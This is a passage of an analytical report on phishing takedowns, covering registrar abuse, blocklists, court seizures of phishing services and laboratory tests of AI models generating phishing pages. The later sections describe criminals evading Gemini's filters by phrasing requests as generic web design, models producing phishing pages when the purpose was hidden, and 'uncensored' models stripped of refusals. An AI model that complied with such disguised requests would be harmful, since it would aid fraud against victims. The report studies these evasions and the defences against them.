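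Money may explain some of this inaction. Some registrars sell domains for under two dollars and reward customers who buy in bulk. Criminals rarely renew domains, but they keep buying thousands more. In November 2025 one registrar created 10,848 meaningless .bond names in just over five hours, and all of them ended up on blocklists. Rose and Aaron argue that selling to criminals can make business sense even when it earns almost nothing, because checking customers costs money and may drive away legitimate ones. They also infer that many criminals pay with real money rather than stolen cards, since registrars would have reacted to a large number of refunds.

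Rose and Aaron inferred the profit motive without access to the companies' accounts. Their sponsors include Spamhaus and other organisations whose blocklists they used, though they say the sponsors did not influence the findings. The differences between registrars support their argument. Five registrars accounted for half of the blocklisted domains, and at one of them 88% of new registrations ended up on a blocklist. Other registrars grew without attracting unusual levels of abuse.

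ICANN plans to look for weak registrars without waiting for complaints. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), it would rank companies on indicators of abuse to choose which to review, then check whether reported domains stay active for less time over the next two quarters.

### When the wrong site disappears

Removing a phishing page can harm the owner of a hacked website. An interviewee from a takedown company told Hutchings and colleagues that he or she estimated 80% of phishing pages were on hacked websites, and that a fifth of hosts removed the whole website instead of just the page. If hacked websites were spread evenly across hosts, about 16% of all phishing takedowns would have removed a legitimate site. This figure rests on one person's estimates and is probably lower now, because criminals register more of their own domains. Still, it suggests that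 this damage could be common even when every report is correct.

Suspending a domain can do even more damage, because a registrar cannot suspend only part of it. If a free hosting service gives each customer an address under its own domain, suspending that domain to remove one phishing page would take down every customer's site. ICANN's contracts do not directly require such services to police their customers, but the GAC's briefing describes a proposal to require it through the terms that registrars and registries set.

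Criminals can also steal an honest owner's registrar password and add new addresses under the owner's domain. The domain then looks as if someone set it up for fraud, and the registrar may suspend it.

One interviewee who handles takedown requests had caught typing errors and missing hyphens that would have taken down the wrong domain. Several others had seen companies request the removal of their own marketing or recruitment sites because the fraud team did not know the sites existed. Two interviewees called false positives extremely rare, while seven others said the accidental removal of legitimate sites was a problem. They may all be describing the same error rate, since people who request takedowns often don't learn of their mistakes.

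Blocklists carry a similar risk when networks use them to block whole domains. Schools, companies and some internet providers run protective DNS, which checks each domain name a user's device looks up and blocks those on the list. The lookup contains the domain name but not the folder or page, so protective DNS cannot block a phishing page on a bakery's hacked website without blocking the whole site.

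*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) checked a week of real lookups on a network for research and education institutions against three free blocklists that claim to cover only security threats. The data, from June 2025, contained 890 million answers and 1.79 million different names. One list matched 27 of these names, another 236 and the third 2,907.

Together, the lists would have blocked about 3,140 names, or fewer than one in 500. Only 30 of those names were on more than one list, so a user's protection would have depended almost entirely on which list the network chose. In one case, a curator kept blocking a popular domain that another curator had made sure not to block. Either at least one of them was wrong, or they disagreed about what counts as a threat. Plonka and colleagues could not easily find out which, because the lists generally don't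 give a reason for each entry.

The study did not check how many of the 3,140 names were harmless, so it gives no false positive rate. The lack of overlap doesn't prove that the lists are poor, since one focused on phishing and scams and another on malware. The missing reasons for listings are a more serious problem, because without them a network manager can't tell a mistaken listing from a real threat, and an owner who wants to get off a list doesn't know what to disprove.

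### How an owner gets a site back

An owner has to appeal separately to each company that acted. A host may restore a hacked site once the owner has closed the security hole. One hosting company told Hutchings and colleagues that it explains the repair to customers, requires it before restoring the site, and rarely sees the same break-in again. But a takedown company said that 10–15% of phishing sites reappeared in the same place within a week. To have a Chrome warning removed, the owner can request a review through Search Console, Google's tool for people who run websites. Other blocklists have their own procedures, and a network that copied an old version of a list may keep blocking the site after the list's curator has corrected the mistake.

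The Digital Services Act generally requires a host that removes an EU customer's content or closes their account to give the reason and explain how to challenge the decision. Larger online platforms must also run a complaints procedure, but an ordinary web host usually does not count as a platform.

Owners of generic domains have no equivalent right under ICANN's 2024 rules. NetBeacon, an organisation that works on domain abuse, proposed in 2025 that registrars and registries be required to offer a way to contest mistaken suspensions. ICANN chose instead to address bulk registration by new customers and checks on customers' other domains in its first round of new policy. The owner of a wrongly suspended shop therefore has to rely on the registrar's own procedure or go to court, which may take far longer than the shop can survive without sales.

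### Reports made in bad faith

People can also abuse takedowns to harm others, and the clearest example comes from copyright. In 2023 Google sued a group that it accused of setting up dozens of accounts and sending thousands of false copyright claims against business competitors. According to Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, the claims led to the removal of more than 100,000 businesses' websites, presumably from Google's search results, and cost the businesses millions of dollars. These are Google's allegations in its own lawsuit, but it was well placed to count the removals because they happened in its own system.

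A false phishing report should be harder to pull off than a false copyright complaint, because a host can see whether a page imitates a bank but usually can't tell whether a shop has permission to use a photograph. Cloaking weakens this protection because the host's employee may see a harmless page whether the report is true or false, and then has to rely on the sender's screenshot, which anyone can forge. In the *PhishTime* test, reports that included evidence got far more cloaked pages onto Google's list, but trusting such evidence from everyone would also help a dishonest competitor get a real shop's site blocked.

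The sender's record therefore matters as much as the report. This may be another reason established takedown companies get faster service than strangers, and why the APWG questions members who keep submitting harmless addresses. The Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms, after giving a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. However, people can escape a bad record by opening new accounts, and the people Google sued had used dozens of accounts.

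### How much proof to ask for

Those who want faster removal argue that the present rules require too little of companies that sell to criminals. CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse* argues that ICANN "missed the mark" with the 2024 changes. Rose and Aaron want stricter, enforceable duties, and their case studies strongly support looking beyond the reported domain. If a customer buys 500 similar names in an afternoon and ten turn out to be phishing sites, more people will be scammed while the registrar waits for reports on the other 490.

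Critics object to treating a blocklist entry as proof. In a mailing list discussion archived by ICANN (2026), one participant called such entries "hearsay" because they repeat someone else's accusation without showing what happened on the domain. The participant accepted that blocklists could help decide which registrations deserve a closer look. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* calls for human rights safeguards in any new policy and notes that recent EU financial laws already allow authorities to have domains taken down.

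The dispute now centres on a proposal that would require a registrar to investigate a customer's other domains after a report about one of them. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) describes this as a fundamental change from checking only the reported name. According to CENTR's *ICANN84 highlights from the discussions on DNS abuse*, registrars and groups representing non-commercial users worry that it could lead to automatic suspension of all a customer's domains. A web designer who registers domains for 200 small businesses could then have all of them suspended because a criminal hacked one.

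Much of the disagreement would disappear if the policy required registrars to investigate reports without also requiring them to suspend the domain. A registrar can see payment details and account history that outsiders can't, so it should be able to tell a web designer from someone who bought 500 random names in one afternoon. For a new domain containing only a copied bank login, quick suspension with an easy appeal seems reasonable, because a mistake would rarely hurt a working business. An established site needs more care, since the phishing page can be removed without suspending the whole domain.

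It is harder to say how often the wider checks would catch innocent customers. Rose and Aaron examined every record by hand but did not report an error rate. A registrar checking thousands of accounts would probably use software instead. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* (2026) reports that ICANN's working group has assessed the proposal's effects on human rights and privacy and opened its draft to public comment for 40 days.

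## Court and police actions against whole phishing services

Many criminals subscribe to a phishing service, which supplies kits, hosting and message-sending tools. The security industry calls this phishing-as-a-service. A registrar that investigates a fraudulent customer may find hundreds of his other domains, but it won't find the service that supplied his pages. Closing one service could stop thousands of campaigns at once.

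A court order usually comes too late for a phishing page that lasts a day, but a phishing service can run for years, which gives a court time to act. Typically, a company whose brand or customers the criminals target sues the operators, often without knowing their names, and asks a judge for control of their domains. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit had launched 40 court-authorised operations by September 2026, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). In September 2025, Cloudflare helped Microsoft act against the phishing service RaccoonO365. Cloudflare (2025) described this as a shift from removing single domains to dismantling everything the group ran on its platform.

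Three services lost their domains in 2026: Tycoon2FA in March, Outsider in June and EvilTokens in September. Criminals used AI in all three, though at different stages of the fraud.

### Tycoon2FA and the two-day dip

Tycoon2FA rented out fake Microsoft and Google login pages that passed everything the victim typed to the real site. When the real site accepted the password and two-factor code, the kit kept the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The criminal could then use the account without logging in. According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), Tycoon2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked by mid-2025 and had an estimated 96,000 victims after 2023.

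On 4 March 2026, Microsoft seized 330 of the service's domains under an order from a federal court in New York. The domains hosted fake login pages and the control panels where customers managed their attacks. Police in six European countries seized more of the infrastructure, and Cloudflare removed the parts that ran on its platform.

CrowdStrike, a security company that cleans up break-ins for its customers, counted the break-ins that came from Tycoon2FA before and after the seizure. *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the daily number fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then returned to the level of early 2026. If attacks were back to normal by 6 March, the operation prevented about a day and a half's worth of attacks.

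This was a small gain for victims. The service had an estimated 96,000 victims over roughly two and a half years, which is about 100 a day, or around 150 in a day and a half. The true number could be several times higher, because the service had probably grown since 2023 and Microsoft never learns of many victims.

Tycoon2FA recovered quickly partly because the seizure missed some of its domains. CrowdStrike lists ten addresses that served Tycoon2FA pages between 4 and 6 March. Seven were on domains the criminals had registered themselves between June 2025 and February 2026, so the operators or their customers already had usable domains outside the 330 seized. CrowdStrike also suggests that the service acquired new server addresses after the seizure, but five of those it lists first appeared on 1 and 2 March, so they may have been routine replacements.

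The operation seems to have worked better on Cloudflare's platform, where one company could remove everything at once. In one campaign CrowdStrike observed, the links led to Cloudflare's phishing warning instead of a login page, and the campaign failed.

The Tycoon2FA case also shows that AI can help a phishing service without producing any phishing pages. The kit used cloaking, which showed visitors from the wrong country a harmless cover page. CrowdStrike found that the operators typically generated these cover pages with AI. To an AI developer, such a request would have looked like one for an ordinary company website.

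CrowdStrike's count covers only its own customers, and its data end in March. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress that they continue, but it also supports these operations and has joined similar ones. Microsoft published its account on the day of the seizure, too early to report any effect. In September, Microsoft (2026) said it was disrupting more than 45,000 attacks a month that used this login-relaying method. That figure covers every kit of this type, and Microsoft gave no earlier number for comparison. Tycoon2FA may have declined later in the year, but no published count shows it.

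### How Outsider's customers used Gemini

Outsider was a phishing kit used by criminals who sent text messages about unpaid tolls, undelivered parcels and expiring reward points. The messages linked to pages that collected card numbers, bank logins and the codes needed to approve a payment. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a subscription cost as little as $88 a week and included more than 290 templates. The operators worked from China, according to Google, and sold the kit through Telegram.

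Google sued Outsider's operators in Manhattan on 12 June 2026. Some of Outsider's customers had used Google's AI model, Gemini, and most browsers relied on Google's blocklist to warn people about those customers' pages. *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026) describes the case as Google's first over misuse of Gemini.

Google alleges in its complaint that Outsider gave its customers step-by-step instructions for making new scam pages with AI. Customers asked Gemini or another model for the code of an ordinary-looking web page, without mentioning fraud or stolen data. They then pasted the code into Outsider's software, which added the functions that captured what victims typed. Paubox, an email security company, reports that Google said the criminals worded the requests as generic web design to avoid being flagged.

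Gemini therefore received a harmless request and returned a harmless page. The fraud became visible only when the customer combined the page with the kit and a deceptive text message, which he did outside Gemini. A filter that judged each request separately would have had little basis for blocking this one, and blocking all such requests would have shut out many honest shops.

Customers who followed the same instructions probably sent similar requests, so comparing accounts could have shown Google a pattern that was not visible in any single request. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* also describes instructions for imitating YouTube and the toll system E-ZPass. If a customer named one of those brands in a request, that was at least one reason to be suspicious.

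Google has not said how many of Outsider's pages contained code from Gemini. The kit included more than 290 templates, so customers could run most of the usual scams without an AI model. The complaint also mentions AI platforms other than Gemini. Even a perfect filter on Gemini might therefore have prevented only a small share of the harm.

AI also left much of the kit unchanged. The security company Group-IB found that Outsider's pages followed a fixed naming pattern and that one file name was unique to the kit. Even if a customer pasted in an AI-generated page that looked entirely new, a scanner could still recognise the kit's own files, provided it got past the kit's setting for blocking security crawlers.

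### Counting Outsider's sites and losses

Between 14 November 2025 and 14 April 2026, Google identified 9,000 fake websites and more than 1.59 million web addresses belonging to Outsider, or about 177 addresses per site. Some news reports confused the two figures, and Swift's article calls the addresses "more than 1.5 million fake websites".

Counting blocked addresses can make a blocklist look far more effective than it is. Suppose a blocklist includes 150 of the 177 addresses at every Outsider site. It blocks 1.35 million addresses, or 85% of the total, but each of the 9,000 sites still has 27 working links. If the criminals use those links in their next batch of messages, the recipients get no warning. Blocking all 9,000 domains instead could protect more people, although the count of blocked entries would be 150 times smaller.

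ThreatCluster's *Dismantling of The Outsider Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026), a machine-written summary of research by Tapetum Labs, reports that a leak in Outsider's software exposed the network addresses of 123,638 victims on 1,017 domains over five months, or about 122 per domain. If these domains were typical, Outsider had more web addresses than victims. That would make sense if the service gave each recipient a personal link, as many of the largest phishing attacks did in 2018 and 2019. The summary does not make clear whether everyone it calls a victim entered any data.

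Estimates of the money lost differ even more. The FBI attributed at least 3.87 million stolen cards and about $1.9 billion in losses to Outsider since July 2023. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* reports hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions".

The FBI's estimate works out to $491 a card. US sentencing guidelines have long counted a stolen card as a loss of at least $500, and 3.87 million cards at $500 each is $1.94 billion. The FBI may therefore have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount instead of adding up actual thefts, though it has not explained its method.

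James (2026), in *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*, notes that Google's count is narrower than the FBI's. That explains only part of the difference. If 300,000 people had each lost $491, the total would be $147 million, less than a tenth of the FBI's figure. Some victims lost more than one card, because the kit could display a false rejection of the first and prompt them for another, but this is unlikely to account for ten cards each. The safest conclusion is that Outsider stole a very large number of cards and that nobody has published a reliable figure for how much money criminals took from those cards.

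### What Google's blocklist contributed

Google's announcement of the lawsuit doesn't mention Safe Browsing, and the company has not published an estimate of how many people its warnings protected from Outsider. Brittain's *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit* reports that Google "detected" the addresses, which could mean before or after victims opened them.

Google could probably also have estimated how long a page made with Gemini's help stayed off the Safe Browsing list and how many people received the link in the meantime. It had Gemini's records of requests, the time at which Safe Browsing listed each address, and reports from Android phones, a combination no outside researcher has.

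The text messages give a rough measure of how often people report scam texts. Over two weeks in May, Outsider's customers sent Android users 2.5 million messages linking to its sites, and users flagged 55,000 texts as spam. If the flagged texts were among the 2.5 million, recipients reported about one in 45. That rate could be enough to discover a large campaign quickly, but a criminal who sent only 40 messages might never be reported.

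### Outsider after the seizures

The FBI announced its own action, Operation Ghost Hook, a day after Google sued. According to CyberScoop, the authorities took the domains of the core administration servers, an online storefront, thousands of domains registered through US providers, and roughly $100,000 from payment wallets. The FBI also used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to get information about the service's customers. Reports of the operation mention no arrests.

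The money the FBI seized was a modest loss for the operators, equal to a little over two months' income. Group-IB had counted more than 230 paying users in Outsider's main Telegram group, who would have brought in $46,000 a month at $200 each.

Outsider survived its takedown, and its customers were soon active again, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*. Three weeks after the announcement, Group-IB's researchers received a text message that led to an Outsider page imitating Singapore's Land Transport Authority. They also found more than 700 new domains, compared with more than 10,000 before the operation.

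It is much less certain whether Outsider shrank, because the answer depends entirely on how Group-IB's figures are read. Group-IB calls the 700 "pages" in one place and "domains" in another, and gives no period for the earlier 10,000.

| Reading of Group-IB's figures | Monthly rate before | First month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 new pages, against 100,000 pages from December to May | About 16,700 | 700 | Down 96% |
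| 700 new domains, against 10,000 domains over the same six months | About 1,700 | 700 | Down 58% |
| 700 new domains, against 10,000 domains since July 2023 | About 290 | 700 | More than doubled |

The count of 700 domains may also cover more than a month, because Group-IB published it in September. Some decline seems likely, since the service lost its servers, its sales channel and thousands of domains all at once. But the figures don't show how large the decline was, or that the operation failed.

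### EvilTokens and the genuine sign-in page

EvilTokens let criminals take over Microsoft email accounts without learning the password. It misused a login method for devices such as printers and smart televisions, on which typing a password is awkward. The attack went as follows:

1. The criminal's software asked Microsoft to log in a new device, and Microsoft issued a short code.
2. An email sent the victim to a fake Microsoft or DocuSign page. The page showed the code and told the victim to enter it on a Microsoft site to verify their identity.
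3. The victim opened the genuine Microsoft site, entered the code and passed the usual security checks.
4. Microsoft logged in the criminal's device, which could keep its access even after the victim changed the password.

In the EvilTokens attacks, the fake page only displayed a code, and the victim signed in on the real site. This is consistent with both Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, which describes attacks with no fake login pages, and Roberts' (2026) *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’*, which describes fake pages.

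A blocklist could therefore list only the page in the second step, since it could not list Microsoft's own site. The fake page had no password box to identify it as phishing, and Google's blocklist missed every unreported page of this kind in the 2023 decoy tests. Microsoft was better placed to intervene because it issued the codes and handled every login.

Criminals used AI mainly after breaking into a victim's email account. According to Greig, EvilTokens could summarise the victim's emails, identify who approved payments and draft messages impersonating people the victim trusted. Criminals had previously spent days or weeks reading an inbox to find opportunities for fraud. AI may also have helped vary the initial phishing emails, since Huntress found no two identical lures among 344 victim organisations in one wave.

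EvilTokens used several AI models, and OpenAI helped Microsoft act against it. Devendorf (2026) reports in *EvilTokens* that one of the models the service used to summarise emails was Meta's Llama, an open-weight model. OpenAI could close an account that the service used, but Meta would have no account to close if the operators ran Llama on their own server.

London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men on 11 September 2026 on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering, and later released them on bail. Microsoft obtained court orders to seize 50 websites and had other domains disabled (150 according to Greig, more than 175 according to Roberts). Microsoft linked the phishing service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. Investigators traced about $1.1 million in payments to its operators between October 2025 and June 2026.

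The arrests make EvilTokens an important comparison with Tycoon2FA, whose operators remained free after losing their domains. CrowdStrike argues that seizures are much less effective when police cannot also make arrests, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after count for EvilTokens. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that helped with the investigation, reports in *Consumer Protection Tuesday* that the operator was planning versions for Gmail and for Okta, which manages workplace logins. The operation may therefore have prevented attacks that had not yet begun, which such a count would not include.

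Another criminal could also build a replacement, since the general method is public. Investigators found that AI had written much of EvilTokens' software from plain instructions, so a competitor may need less skill and time than the makers of older services did.

### Where the customers go

Closing a phishing service prevents less crime if its customers move to another, a pattern researchers call displacement. Microsoft acknowledges that criminals often do this and names Tycoon2FA as one of the services they turned to after earlier operations.

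Microsoft's published figures do not show whether the closure of RaccoonO365 sent its customers to Tycoon2FA. Microsoft seized 338 RaccoonO365 websites in September 2025, and CrowdStrike describes the service as Tycoon2FA's main competitor. If many of its customers had moved, Tycoon2FA's share of phishing should have risen that autumn. But Microsoft's 62% figure for that share dates from mid-2025, before the seizure, and it has published no later one.

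The timing of Google's two lawsuits also suggests that Lighthouse customers may have moved to Outsider. Google sued the alleged operators of Lighthouse, another Chinese service, on 12 November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2025), and Google's count of Outsider's sites begins two days later. However, Outsider had already been running for more than two years, and the start date may only reflect when Google began collecting evidence. To show that customers moved, Google would need a count of Outsider's sites from before 12 November.

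Customers of a seized service had others to move to. In October 2026, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among health organisations, seized domains of YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man. *Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains* (Ahmed, 2026) links these services to more than a billion malicious messages since January, so they were operating while Tycoon2FA, Outsider and EvilTokens lost their domains. Some of their customers may have come from those three, but a large market with many suppliers would produce the same figures even if no customers had moved.

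The FBI may now have better evidence, because it obtained information about Outsider's customers. If it can recognise the same people on other services, it could count how many stopped, how many moved and how long they took to move. This would measure displacement directly instead of inferring it from the size of rival services.

### Costs, evidence and time

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, said of Google's lawsuit, "Not sure this will have any effect, but I support the effort". The best evidence for his doubt is the count of Tycoon2FA attacks, which fell sharply on the day of the seizure and recovered within days. Google itself wrote that litigation alone would not end such scams.

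Microsoft responds to such doubts by pointing to the burden that repeated action places on criminals. Its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) acknowledges that criminals adapt quickly and describes how the company tracks their attempts to rebuild so that it can act again. According to Microsoft, RedVDS, a service that rented out cheap virtual computers for phishing, lost more than 95% of its infrastructure after an operation in January 2026. That is a much larger effect than CrowdStrike found for Tycoon2FA, but Microsoft measured only infrastructure and did not report how many attacks RedVDS's former customers carried out from elsewhere.

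A phishing service can replace lost domains cheaply. Some registrars sell them for under two dollars, so Tycoon2FA could have replaced all 330 for less than $700. Losing customers' trust may cost more. A customer who has paid for a month and finds his control panel gone may not renew, and one whose details the FBI has obtained may stop altogether. Neither CrowdStrike nor Microsoft has published figures for cancelled subscriptions.

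Legal pressure also makes operators more cautious about whom they serve. Tycoon2FA's operator turned away Microsoft's investigators and insisted on an introduction from someone he trusted. This requirement also keeps out beginners, the customers that easy-to-use kits attract. But it makes the next investigation harder, because police and companies have fewer ways to see the service from the inside.

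The evidence from an operation can help even if the service recovers. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* describes how the non-profit sent data about Tycoon2FA's domains to national computer emergency teams on the day of the seizure. The teams could use the data to warn organisations that had been in contact with those domains. Nobody has reported how many compromised accounts were secured as a result. Securing even a few hundred would have helped more people than the two-day fall in attacks did.

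None of these cases has a control group, so no one can observe how many attacks would have happened without the seizures. Reported phishing rose worldwide in the months after the Tycoon2FA operation, but it might have risen even more if the domains had stayed up. Companies also tend to act against a service when it is largest, so it may shrink afterwards even without court action.

CrowdStrike's two-day dip is nevertheless fairly strong evidence of a short effect, because the fall began on the day of the seizure. A slower effect is much harder to detect. Investigators could make this easier by counting the victims of the target service and of its main rivals each week, from three months before a seizure to six months after it. If the number of victims fell for the seized service and rose by the same amount for its rivals, its customers probably moved to those rivals. If the combined number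 fell and stayed low after several such operations, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that repeated pressure works.

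## Laboratory tests of AI models that build phishing pages

Outsider's customers used AI to add pages to a kit that already worked. Researchers have also asked models for complete phishing pages to test whether a model can replace the kit. In these experiments, researchers can count refusals and broken pages, which investigators of real attacks seldom see.

### Inspecting pages and running them

Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023), in *From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. The models were supposed to refuse an open request for a phishing attack, but all four wrote phishing pages when the request hid its purpose. Three coders then examined 80 pages from each model, ten for each of eight types of attack, and passed a page if it included every function requested. They passed 72 of GPT-4's pages and 41 of Bard's.

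In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether each page saved the passwords typed into it, because a page can contain a login form and a script for saving passwords and still fail to save any. Their software opened each page, typed in made-up login details, pressed the button and looked for those details in a file on the test server. A page failed if the file did not contain them.

Ji and colleagues asked 14 models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo. Four were large models accessed through online interfaces, and six were smaller open-weight models. The other four were "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The researchers sent 30,192 requests in all.

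The results reflect what a persistent attacker who cannot program could achieve. When an output was in the wrong format, the researchers asked again. They also picked out 9,383 poor pages, improved the requests, and had the models redo them. They never repaired the code by hand, as a more skilled criminal could have.

### Pages that display and pages that work

The models answered 96.8% of the requests, and 96.2% of the answers displayed as a proper web page. Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online and showed them generated pages next to the real ones. The main ratings, from 36 of these people, average 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "slightly similar". Only 38.7% of the displayed pages (10,889) stored the login details.

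These averages combine very different models. The table shows seven of the 14, with the figures for all four brands together.

| Model | Type | Requests answered | Similarity to the real page (1–5) | Displayed pages that stored the password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Closed | 95.3% | 3.05 | 89.7% |
| Llama 4 | Open-weight, large | 99.9% | 2.36 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 99.2% | 2.94 | 70.9% |
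| Qwen 3 | Open-weight, small | 99.4% | 2.67 | 50.5% |
| Daredevil | Uncensored, small | 100% | 1.88 | 36.0% |
| GPT 5 | Closed | 81.2% | 2.20 | 33.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | Open-weight, small | 90.5% | 1.29 | 4.0% |

The most common failure, accounting for 7,061 of 17,232, was that the page accepted the password and reported success without saving anything. Many other pages had a button that did nothing, or no form at all. The models were much better at building the visible part of a page than at writing the script behind it.

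Criminals can choose which model they use, so the 38.7% average matters less to them than GPT 4.1's results, which ranged from 86.3% to 94.1% depending on the brand. They can also make repeated attempts, since Gemini took only about 22 seconds and a fifth of a cent per page. If each attempt has a 70.9% chance of working, three attempts produce at least one working page 97.5% of the time. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, so it may be too high. Criminals can easily check whether a page works by entering a false password, and many of those in the victim data from 2018 and 2019 seem to have tested their pages before the first victim arrived.

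The similarity ratings are harder to interpret. The raters saw the real page beside the copy, whereas a victim sees only the copy and may not remember what the real page looks like. A page that scores 2 next to the original might still fool someone who is worried about a locked account. Ji and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to rate pages from real kits, so it isn't known whether those would have scored higher.

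### Why the uncensored models did badly

Uncensored models rarely exceeded 45.4% on any brand, even when the request openly asked for phishing. Ji and colleagues conclude that capable models that people can trick are the greater danger. That is a fair reading of their results, but the comparison is partly between large and small models, since all four uncensored models had only seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The researchers acknowledge this and say that strong uncensored models of the largest size are not consistently available.

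Llama 4 complicates the conclusion further because Meta released it as an open-weight model, so anyone with enough expensive hardware can run it privately. Ji and colleagues class it as commercial because they used it through an online interface. It came second in the functional test and failed to answer only two of 2,072 requests. An uncensored model of that size would probably do much better than the four in the test.

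All 14 models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The GPT 4.1 version dates from April 2025, the Gemini preview from June 2025 and the GPT 5 version, actually GPT 5.1, from November 2025. Newer models are better at programming, so they are less likely to build a phishing page that fails to save the password a victim enters. Their refusals may have become stricter or looser, but these results don't show which.

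### What refusals changed

OpenAI's GPT 5 was much less useful for phishing than its older GPT 4.1. GPT 5 declined 24% of the requests for a Wells Fargo page, compared with about 8% for GPT 4.1, and 12% of the requests for a Facebook page, compared with none. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 hardly ever declined, so the higher refusal rate does not hold for commercial models in general.

Refusals account for only part of the difference between the two OpenAI models. Most of GPT 5's pages were plain login pages, and only 161 of 1,682 contained the brand's name. In another 347 cases, the script it wrote sent the visitor to a different address without saving the login details. Ji and colleagues think this may be a way of withholding the harmful part, though they don't claim to know the cause.

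At most 161 of the 2,072 requests to GPT 5, or 8%, produced a working page that named the brand. GPT 4.1 produced 1,975 pages, of which 1,771 worked and 1,858 named the brand, so at least 1,654 (1,771 + 1,858 − 1,975) did both. That is 80% of its requests. A developer can apparently make its model far less useful to a phisher while still answering most requests.

That protection is weaker against people who add the bank's name and logo themselves, or who get the password-saving script from a kit, as the Outsider customers who used Gemini did.

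Refusals also vary with the tool people use to reach a model. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested coding agents, in which a model creates files and runs commands by itself. They report on 40 agents, each given five requests to copy the same website. The paper says in describing its method that no model refused, but it reports in its results that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 did.

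The usage figures support the results. Claude Opus 4.5 processed about 520 tokens (fragments of words) and produced no website, while the older Claude Opus 4 processed about 370,000 and produced a site that ran for all five requests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic seems to have made a newer model more cautious. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation as Opus 4.5, produced a site that ran for three of the five requests.

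OpenAI's GPT 5.2-Codex produced a site for all five, and its copies were among the closest in the test. The restraint that Ji and colleagues saw in GPT 5 therefore did not extend to every later OpenAI model, although the two studies used different requests and target websites.

A score of zero in such a test does not always mean that the model refused. Llama 4 Maverick, which Ji and colleagues also used, produced no site that ran in Malloy and Tegawende's test. Llama models tended to describe the code in the chat instead of creating the files, and the researchers did not make the small repairs that many sites needed. A developer that relied on this result would badly underestimate what the model can do with a different tool. Malloy and Tegawende counted a site as successful if it opened without errors, and did not check whether it could store a password.

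### Kits as a substitute

Ji and colleagues compared the generated pages with 64 real kits for the same four brands, which the APWG had collected between 2021 and 2025. Of these kits, 37 (57.8%) worked and 14 did not. They could not check the other 13 because the address for the stolen data was still a placeholder.

The 57.8% figure includes those 13 kits as failures, but a buyer would fill in his own address. Without them, 37 of 51 kits worked, or 72.5%. The researchers report that three models beat the kits, but only GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 exceeded 72.5%, while Gemini roughly equalled it.

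Phishing kits also reproduced logos more often, because they include the original image files. An image-recognition tool found the right logo on 42.2% of kit pages and 18.2% of generated ones. But it found no logo on any Wells Fargo page, including those from 19 kits. Phishpedia, a phishing detector that matches logos, recognised nine of those kits, so the first tool probably can't identify the Wells Fargo logo. For the other three brands, the shares are 60% for kits and 24% for generated pages.

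A criminal who wants a fake PayPal page can buy a kit, so he loses little if every capable model refuses to help. Refusals would hinder him more if he wanted to imitate a small bank such as Larkfield, for which there may be no kit. Ji and colleagues left out less famous brands because a poor copy might only show that a model had seen little of the brand in training. That is sensible for comparing models, but it excludes the targets for which refusals could matter most.

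### Recognising a malicious request

Saha Roy and colleagues also built a detector that checks each request before the AI model answers it. They trained a small language model on requests they had labelled as phishing or harmless. It classified 94% of individual requests correctly, and 96% when it was also given the earlier messages in the conversation. It did about equally well on individual requests written by Claude (93.5%) and Bard (95.5%), although its training examples came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

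Even with 96% accuracy, the detector would mostly flag harmless requests if phishing requests were rare. Suppose one in every thousand web-design requests comes from a phisher, and the detector is wrong 4% of the time on both malicious and harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 96 of the 100 malicious ones but also flag 3,996 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 43 would be right. The researchers tested it on roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests, so their accuracy figure doesn't show how often its flags would be wrong when phishing is rare.

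A developer could still use such a detector to choose which conversations to examine more closely. If one in a thousand requests is for phishing, refusing everything the detector flags would turn away about 40 honest customers for each criminal. The true share may be higher or lower, and AI models, not criminals, wrote the test requests, following the researchers' examples.

Few other researchers have worked on this stage. In *SoK* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of phishing text written by language models, mostly emails, and left out web pages. Of the 18 defences they describe, 15 examine the finished text and only three, including the one by Saha Roy and colleagues, examine the request to the model. They also warn that most of the studies measure whether the text looks plausible, and fewer measure whether people click or hand over information.

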